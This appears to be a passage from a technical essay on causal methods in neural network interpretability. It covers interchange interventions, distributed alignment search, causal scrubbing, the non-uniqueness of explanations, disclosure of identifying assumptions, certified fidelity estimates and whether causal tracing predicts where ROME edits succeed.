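This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention, and interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the simple model's prediction. Even if h has no effect on the output, the accuracy is above zero, because the prediction is still right whenever the two inputs have the same partial sum, as 6.7% of random pairs do. When the output is yes or no, even guessing scores 50%.

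The score also depends on which swaps the researcher draws. If the simple model has many variables, she might swap each with probability 0.1 or 0.5. Asiaee points out that the higher probability is a much more severe test of the model, so the two scores support different claims.

### The current theory

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out the general theory, which they published in its current form in 2025. The map sorts the network's variables into separate groups, one for each variable of the simple model, plus a group to ignore. For each group except the ignored one, a function converts the group's values into values of the simple variable. If τ translates states and ω translates interventions, the requirement is

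τ(state of the network under i) = state of the simple model under ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω covers. Any map of this kind combines three steps: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one.

In one example from Geiger and colleagues, a small network computes the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. One hidden unit holds x₁ − x₂ and another holds x₂ − x₁, but each holds zero if its difference is negative. A third holds x₁ + x₂, and the output is half the sum of all three. For inputs 3 and 7, the units hold 0, 4 and 10, and the output is 7. Geiger and colleagues ignore the third unit, merge the other two, and keep only the information about which input is larger. The resulting simple model outputs that input.

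A swap of unit values shows that the simple model is not an abstraction of the network, although it has been presented as one and gives the right output for every input. If we run the network on 3 and 7 but give the first two units the values they take on 7 and 3, they hold 4 and 0, and the output is (4 + 0 + 10) / 2 = 7. In the simple model, the same swap makes x₁ count as the larger number, so the output is 3. The network adds half the difference between its inputs to half their sum and never selects one of them.

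Real networks rarely match a simple model perfectly, so the theory also has a graded version. The researcher chooses a measure of distance between the two models' results, a probability distribution over interventions, and a summary statistic such as the mean. If she counts only exact matches between outputs, the result is interchange intervention accuracy. In another pair of models, the outputs differ by 10 in 45% of cases and match in the rest. Geiger and colleagues calculate an average difference of 4.5 for this pair, and the accuracy would be 55%.

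### Distributed alignment search

A network does not have to reserve a separate activation for each variable. Suppose the layer after the first addition has two activations,

h₁ = 0.8S − 0.6c

h₂ = 0.6S + 0.8c,

and the network computes the total as 0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂. No swap of a single activation then gives 12.

| Swapped in from the source | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.6 | 6.2 | 9 |
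| h₁ | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.36 |
| h₂ | 1.6 | 8.8 | 12.64 |
| S = 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ | 4 | 8 | 12 |

The last row requires a rotation. The researcher describes the layer by the coordinates S and c instead of h₁ and h₂, swaps S alone, and rotates back. This changes both activations but leaves c unchanged.

Earlier theories of abstraction required each variable of the simple model to have its own set of activations, so they did not cover this case. Geiger and colleagues extend the theory to interventions that change only part of what an activation holds. As with ordinary interventions, the result must be the same whether S or c is changed first, and a later change to S must override an earlier one.

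Distributed alignment search, which dates from 2023, finds the rotation by training:

1. Decide how many coordinates of the rotated layer will stand for the variable.
2. Rotate the base and source activations, replace those coordinates of the base with the source's, and rotate back.
3. Let the network finish the calculation with the new activations.
4. Adjust the rotation so that the simple model's prediction becomes a more probable output, and repeat with other pairs. The network's own weights do not change.

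With A for the learned map and D for a matrix that picks out the chosen coordinates, Grant and colleagues write step 2 as

new activations = A⁻¹[(I − D)A(base) + D A(source)].

The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that she did not use in training.

A central experiment in the original work used a task called hierarchical equality. The network receives four short lists of numbers and has to decide whether the answer to "are the first two lists the same?" matches the answer to "are the last two the same?". Sutter, Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), using three-layer networks that were right more than 99% of the time. They tested one algorithm that first works out both equalities, one that first works out only whether the first two lists are equal, and one that merely copies the first list.

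With rotations, the accuracy of both equality algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original experiment. The copying algorithm stayed at around 50% everywhere, no better than guessing. This suggests that the network compares the lists early and has combined the answers by the third layer. *Interpretability at scale*, also from 2023, applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion weights, and found alignments with simple models containing two yes-or-no variables.

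### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention should change the output in a predicted way, whereas causal scrubbing (Chan et al., 2022) makes changes that should leave the output the same. The researcher hypothesizes which features of the input each activation depends on, then replaces every activation with its value from a randomly drawn input that shares those features. She freely resamples whatever she hypothesized to be irrelevant.

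In the adding network, suppose a researcher claims that h depends only on a + b. For the input (2, 3, 4), she can replace h with its value on any input whose first two digits add up to 5, such as (1, 4, 9), and the total should stay at 9. If h instead holds only a, the replacement value is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 5, and the output is right only one time in six.

The test can pass a claim that is too detailed, because a more detailed claim allows fewer replacements. If she claims that h depends on a and b separately, she can draw only inputs that begin with 2 and 3. The value of h then stays the same and the claim passes, even if h holds only the sum. Scrubbing can therefore refute a claim that some detail makes no difference, but not a claim that it does.

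According to Asiaee, causal scrubbing either tests how faithful a simplified explanation is or measures the effect of the selected components, depending on which score the researcher reports.

### Two algorithms that both score 100%

A perfect score can mislead even when the map is a simple rotation. Suppose a layer only stores the three digits a, b and c, and the next layer adds all three at once. The digits are (2, 3, 4) for the base and (7, 1, 5) for the source. The researcher can describe the stored digits by the coordinates a + b, a − b and c, or by b + c, b − c and a.

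| Swapped in from the source | Stored values after the swap | Output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b = 8 | 3.5, 4.5, 4 | 12 | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| b + c = 6 | 2, 2.5, 3.5 | 8 | 2 + 6 = 8 |

Both algorithms pass for every pair of inputs, although the network computes neither partial sum. The swaps also create half-digits, which no ordinary input would produce there. The two findings are compatible, since each correctly predicts the result of its own swap. They conflict only if the researcher takes either score as evidence of the order in which the network adds.

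Sutter and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, if the map can be any reversible function and not just a rotation, it can align any network with any algorithm for the same task.

| Assumption | Their case for it |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable | Texts and digital images are |
| In every layer, different inputs produce different activations | Almost certain for a transformer with random weights, ignoring rounding |
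| In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output | Seems to hold in practice for language models, but can fail in theory |
| The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order | Likely, given the size of modern networks |
| The network performs the task correctly | It would be impractical to evaluate one that does not |

The second and third assumptions explain why the theorem holds. If the activations determine the input, a flexible enough map can recover the input and compute the value that any chosen algorithm would give a variable. If the network can produce every output from some set of activations, the map can also turn a swapped value into activations that produce the predicted answer. The map then performs the algorithm that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

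The layer with h₁ and h₂ violates the second assumption because it holds only a + b and c. The inputs (2, 3, 4) and (1, 4, 4) produce the same activations there, although b + c is 7 for the first and 8 for the second. No map could recover b + c from these activations, so the layer provides evidence about the order of addition. Such evidence is probably rare in transformers, where each component adds to the running vector and seldom erases what was already there.

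### Flexible maps in practice

The theorem proves that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the hierarchical-equality experiment with a small reversible neural network as the map in place of the rotation. Accuracy for the two equality algorithms was close to perfect in all three layers, so the apparent difference between early and late layers disappeared. With the most complex map, accuracy exceeded 80% even for networks with random weights. Accuracy for the copying algorithm was still about 50%, which they attribute to the map being too small.

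They also tested the Pythia models on the task of naming the indirect object. Their proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order or the reverse order the second time. The two smallest models, with 31 million and 70 million weights, never learn the task, yet flexible maps could align the algorithm with them too. For models with random weights, the alignment was 100% accurate at every size. Those models do not satisfy the fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

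### Many explanations of one small network

Limiting the map to individual neurons does not restore uniqueness either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list every possible explanation under stated restrictions.

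They first searched for circuits that give the right answers with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", consistently with the neurons that feed it. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. This search found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

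These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they contain the same algorithm and differ only in which neurons carry it out. The task also makes it unusually easy for an explanation to pass. Apart from random noise, it has only four inputs, so there are 16 ordered pairs of inputs to swap between, compared with a million in the adding task.

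Further experiments suggest that the problem would persist in larger networks. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

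### Three ways to narrow the choice

The simplest reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers already do. This excludes the maps used in their theorem, and in their largest Pythia model the linear map's accuracy followed the model's performance fairly closely during training. But some research suggests that networks encode certain concepts non-linearly, and a linear map would miss those. Linearity also doesn't guarantee a unique answer, as the stored digits show. Finally, the linear map sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task.

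Another reply is to test the map on new kinds of input. The flexible maps did well on new sentences, but their accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing. A map that works only for familiar names has probably memorised something about them, so such tests help expose overfitting. They would not help with the stored digits, because both rotations work for every number.

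Researchers could also prefer the simplest explanation, but in Méloux and colleagues' experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. It is similarly hard to decide how complex the map should be. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers who trained classifiers to read information from activations argued about how complex a classifier should be and never settled it. One proposal from that debate was to check how much a classifier could memorise. Researchers can run a similar check here by testing an alignment on a network with random weights. If it scores as well there as on the trained network, its score is no evidence of what the trained network learned.

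Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions, and physicists use both. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may likewise be content with any explanation that works. This is reasonable as long as they do not claim that the network runs the algorithm in that explanation and no other.

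### What theory has to supply

A researcher whose swaps fit two algorithms equally well needs an assumption from outside her data to choose between them. Econometricians face a similar problem. The training programme's records fitted several versions of the programme, and only an assumption about how people choose could rule any of them out. Heckman and Pinto therefore want researchers to specify the model before they turn to the data.

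Unlike the analyst of the training programme, who lacks facts, the researcher already knows what the network does at the level of activations, but she has no reason to prefer one simplified description of it over another.

Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which explanations the evidence cannot distinguish and claiming only what those explanations have in common. They add that the available variation limits what anyone can learn. If sentiment and topic always change together in a set of texts, a method that learns concepts from those changes will not separate the two.

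Restricting the map to rotations resembles Brinch and colleagues' use of straight lines, which gave the same average effect whichever version of the programme was true. Assuming linearity can give a definite answer in both cases, but that answer may be wrong. Economists can sometimes use a theory of choice instead of assuming a straight line, but there is no equally developed theory of how networks encode information. Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them towards the view that networks encode information linearly, but concede that they cannot formally justify it.

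Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to state their identification assumptions openly, as econometricians do. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on these assumptions, and eight at least partly treated a good score, such as alignment accuracy, as if it established the causal claim. The sample is small, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately. Their larger check of 30 papers relied on titles, abstracts and publication details, so it is weak evidence of what the full texts contain.

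Under this proposal, researchers who make a causal claim would list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. A researcher using distributed alignment search could state that she assumes linear encoding, report the accuracy of the same search on a network with random weights, and report whether a rival algorithm fits as well. In the stored-digits example, a rival would fit as well, so she would have to withdraw any claim about which pair the network adds first.

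## How far results of internal interventions generalise

Suppose a researcher ablates an attention head on 200 prompts, the correct answers become less probable, and she reports that the head matters. She may be describing only those 200 prompts, or estimating an average over the population she drew them from. She may also be predicting what would happen with other prompts, in another model, or under another intervention. The table compares these claims with the policy questions of the econometric account.

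| Claim | What it needs besides the measurements | Closest policy question |
|---|---|---|
| The ablation had this effect on these prompts | Nothing | What did the programme do where it ran? |
| It has about this effect, on average, in a population of prompts | A random sample from that population and a margin of error | The same question, asked of everyone eligible |
| It will have this effect on other prompts or in another model | A reason to think that whatever determines the effect is the same there | What would the programme do elsewhere? |
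| A different intervention on the head will succeed | A model that connects the two interventions | What would an untried programme do? |

### What the three causal levels say about a patch

Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's levels of association, intervention and counterfactual to decide which claims a method supports. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim that goes too far |
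|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A classifier predicts refusals from a layer's activations | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | The model represents refusal there |
| Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will work against new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For one harmful request that the model answered, a certain change would have led to a refusal | The change would have caused a refusal in this run | It would do so for other requests |

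They assign trained classifiers and sparse autoencoders to the level of association. Sparse autoencoders describe activations as combinations of a few features at a time. Patching and the search for circuits belong to the level of intervention.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% used language that a reader could take as stronger than the method supported. The most common case was a patching result described with words such as "encodes" or "the circuit". The rate was 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied ones. A language model classified the claims, and it treated "may encode" the same as "encodes". The overall rate falls to 47% if conventional phrases are not counted as too strong. The researchers therefore present it as a measure of how readers could misunderstand the papers, and do not infer that the findings are unreliable.

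Their treatment of the counterfactual level fits people better than networks. They say ordinary patching cannot answer a question about a single run, because the analyst must also infer the hidden factors behind that run and hold them fixed. In a network, those factors are only the prompt and any random numbers used to pick words, so rerunning the prompt with the patch is enough. The pilot study's coding guide lists patching on a single prompt as counterfactual evidence.

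Individual counterfactuals are harder to learn than averages for people but easier for networks, where a single rerun gives the counterfactual for one prompt and an average takes many. A researcher can therefore have evidence at the counterfactual level, the highest in the causal hierarchy, for each of 200 prompts and still know little about the next one, because the levels classify questions and do not measure how widely an answer applies.

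### Disclosing the assumptions

Lin and Liu want authors to list their assumptions. They also want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if so, which strategy supports it. For patching, they name three assumptions: the chosen components account for every causal pathway, the patch does not activate a dormant pathway, and the outcome score reflects the behaviour of interest.

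None of the ten papers in their audit contained what they count as a falsifiability test, and only three had even a partial sensitivity analysis. The count depends heavily on the coder's judgement. For example, the audit records no test for the indirect-object circuit, although Wang and colleagues checked whether their circuit was complete and reported that it was not. In the larger check of 30 papers, two people agreed in only 57% of cases on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions.

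Lin and Liu answer three objections. The first is that this research is engineering, and they reply that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language. The second is that formal disclosure may be premature. They reply that the proposal does not impose any particular causal framework, and that authors would only have to state assumptions their experiments already rely on. The third is that authors will fill the new section with boilerplate, so reviewers would have to tell real tests from empty ones.

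The comparison with econometrics is also difficult because economists need identifying assumptions to infer outcomes that nobody observed, whereas a researcher can compute the average effect of a patch over her prompts without them. The three assumptions on Lin and Liu's list instead support the step from a measured effect to a description of the mechanism. That step needs defending, but none of the assumptions concerns the choice of prompts, so an author could state and test all three without saying which prompts the claim covers.

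### Certifying an average

Asiaee's method, certified interventional fidelity, requires the researcher to first state the population of inputs and interventions, because its target is a mean score, between 0 and 1, over declared distributions of both.

The result can depend on the distribution of interventions tested. Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in a layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits, keeping those whose activations varied most. He then swapped activations between pairs of images and compared the reduced network's answers with the original's. They agreed 99.0% of the time when he swapped each remaining unit's activation with probability 0.1, but 68.9% of the time when the probability was 0.5.

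The method also allows for the common habit of checking results as they come in, which ordinary confidence intervals do not. A researcher may check after every 100 prompts and stop once the interval lies above her target. With ordinary 95% intervals, each check adds another opportunity for error, so the overall risk exceeds 5%. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, which with 95% probability all contain the true mean, so she can stop at any point without raising the risk above 5%.

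The simplest version divides the 5% among the sample sizes. After n prompts, the permitted error is

6 × 0.05 / (π²n²),

which is 3.04% for the first prompt, 0.76% for the second and 0.34% for the third. The whole infinite series adds up to 5%. The freedom to stop early makes the intervals wider. After 2,000 prompts, the margin is ±0.070, compared with ±0.030 for a researcher who used the same kind of bound but fixed the sample size in advance.

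A more efficient version uses imaginary bets. For every candidate mean m, a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that m is wrong. When the next score, B, arrives, her capital is multiplied by

1 + λ(B − m),

where λ is a stake that she chose before seeing B. If m is the true mean, the bets are fair, and the probability that her capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The interval consists of the values of m for which her capital is still below 20. Suppose that m is 0.90, every score is 0.97 and the stake is 0.5. Her capital grows by 3.5% per prompt and passes 20 after 88 prompts, which rules out 0.90. Steady scores make such bets pay off quickly, whereas the simple version ignores how much the scores vary.

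Asiaee applied both versions to circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The score was the share of the gap between the two names recovered by restoring the circuit. A circuit of 13 heads scored 0.972 on average. The betting version needed 102 prompt pairs to establish that the mean was at least 0.90, while the simple version needed 1,875. To establish a mean of at least 0.95, the betting version needed 357 pairs, and the simple version had not succeeded after 2,000.

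A circuit of only three name movers recovered 0.964, which the betting version certified as at least 0.90 after 110 pairs. The activations restored from the clean run already carried the right name, probably because earlier heads had found it, so the result does not show that three heads can perform the task alone. Asiaee says the method addresses estimation and leaves open whether an explanation captures the causal structure.

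A researcher can also concentrate on interventions that have caused failures before. To keep the average correct, she multiplies each score by the intervention's probability under the declared distribution, divided by the probability with which she drew it, so an intervention drawn three times as often as the declared distribution implies counts a third as much. In Asiaee's experiment, a sampler that learned from past failures needed more tests than plain random sampling (a median of 118 against 88) to show that a poor reduction of the digit network agreed with the original less than 70% of the time.

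### Choosing components after seeing the results

A confidence sequence remains valid when a researcher checks one quantity repeatedly, but it does not correct for examining many quantities and reporting the most impressive. Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads affects a behaviour on average, and that she computes an exact 95% interval for each head's effect. She can expect about seven of the intervals to exclude zero by chance. If she reports the interval for the head with the largest estimate as though she had chosen that head beforehand, she will probably report an effect that does not exist.

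One remedy Asiaee describes is to divide the permitted error probability by the number of candidate heads. With the simplest fixed-sample formula, a margin of ±0.05 then requires 1,732 prompt pairs for each of 144 heads, compared with 738 when only one head is tested. Alternatively, a researcher can choose the head on one set of prompts and measure its effect on a fresh set.

It is harder to put a margin of error on a circuit, because the search returns a set of components. Vaidvanathan and colleagues say a known problem of circuit evaluation is that results vary widely across subsamples of data, prompt distributions and ablation methods. They cite studies by Miller, Méloux and their colleagues.

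Sampling alone could change which circuit a search finds. Suppose a search keeps every head with an estimated effect above 0.10, and one head has a true effect of 0.11, estimated with a standard error of 0.02. The search keeps this head in 69% of samples, so searches on two independent samples would differ on whether to include it 43% of the time. With ten such heads and independent errors, the two searches would keep the same set less than 1% of the time. Both circuits might still score well, since each includes the heads with large effects. A certificate for the average score of a fixed circuit therefore does not show that the same search on other prompts would find the same circuit.

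### New prompts and new models

Pearl and Bareinboim's theory of transportability covers cases like the earlier example of Los Angeles and New York. The analyst marks on the graph each mechanism that may differ between the two settings. Joshi and colleagues think neural network researchers have largely not adopted these tools.

When a researcher runs the same network on new prompts, the weights do not change, so the graph needs only one mark, on the distribution of prompts. Suppose that ablating a head lowers a score by 3 on short prompts and by 1 on long ones. If 80% of her test prompts are short, the average drop is 2.6. In an application where only 20% are short, it is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. She can calculate this without new experiments if the short prompts in the application resemble the short prompts in her tests, and likewise for long ones.

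The calculation fails if the application contains prompts of a kind she never tested, for instance in another language. This is a milder form of the positivity problem, because she can write some prompts in the other language and run them, whereas no never-taker will ever take the training course. But she can't test prompts that nobody has thought of yet, such as future jailbreaks.

Moving to another model marks every mechanism as possibly changed, since all the weights may differ. Similar training may produce similar heads, but that is an empirical assumption, and even general findings about patching can change with model size. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked heads by corrupting them and by restoring them on the task of predicting a later year. The two rankings agreed moderately in GPT-2 small, with a correlation of 0.51, but barely in GPT-2 XL, where it was 0.10.

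Joshi and colleagues also cite evidence that edits to a model's weights can stop working when someone rewords the prompt. They think such failures are predictable when assumptions about transport go unexamined. They list as an open question whether the theory could be used to predict, before an edit is made, which prompts it will affect.

### Locating a fact and editing it

The effect of one intervention may also fail to predict the result of a different intervention in the same network. Meng and colleagues decided which layers to edit by using causal tracing, in which they added noise to a subject's name and restored activations. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the tracing result for each fact predicts where an edit of that fact will succeed.

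They used GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. For each fact they measured how much of the correct answer's lost probability returned when they restored the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers. They then used Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME, to insert a false answer at one layer at a time, and scored the edit as

(new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability),

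where both probabilities refer to the false answer. If an edit raises it from 0.02 to 0.99, the score is 0.99.

The correlation between the tracing effect and the edit score was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that researchers usually edit, but editing those layers still worked. Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in edit scores each factor could explain.

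| Used to predict the edit score | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures alone would be weak evidence, because ROME's average score exceeded 96% at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation within most layers for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues repeated the test with three other editing methods and four further editing tasks, in which the choice of layer left much more of the variation in scores unexplained.

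| Task | University's name | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | intact | Make "Sweden" more probable |
| Tracing reversal | intact | Make the answer that the model gives for the noisy name more probable |
| Fact erasure | intact | Make "Spain" less probable |
| Fact amplification | intact | Make "Spain" more probable |
| Fact forcing | noisy | Make "Spain" more probable |

Across these tasks and methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relation was clearest in fact forcing, which has the same noisy input and the same aim as tracing. Even there, a researcher would have done better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early or middle layer. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and when facts were located by setting activations to zero.

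Tracing shows where information about the subject is present in a single run, while an edit changes one of the network's functions. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from other layers, since each layer adds to the running vector. They note, however, that later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, so where it enters should matter, and they leave the hypothesis to later work.

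Makelov and colleagues later found that edits can work through dormant pathways, which supports part of this explanation. Many studies test a claim about location by editing the component and checking that the behaviour changes. Hase and colleagues object that such a test does not show whether an edit elsewhere would have worked equally well.

The average tracing results were a reasonable guide to a default setting for editing. Tracing pointed to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens, and the average results also pointed to early layers, where editing works well. However, the tracing result for a single fact did not help to choose a layer for editing that fact.

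Hase and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to larger models, other kinds of knowledge, or other methods of locating and editing. Whether or not they do, a researcher with access to the weights can try the edit at every layer instead of relying on tracing, test each version on reworded prompts and neighbouring facts, and keep the one that works best.
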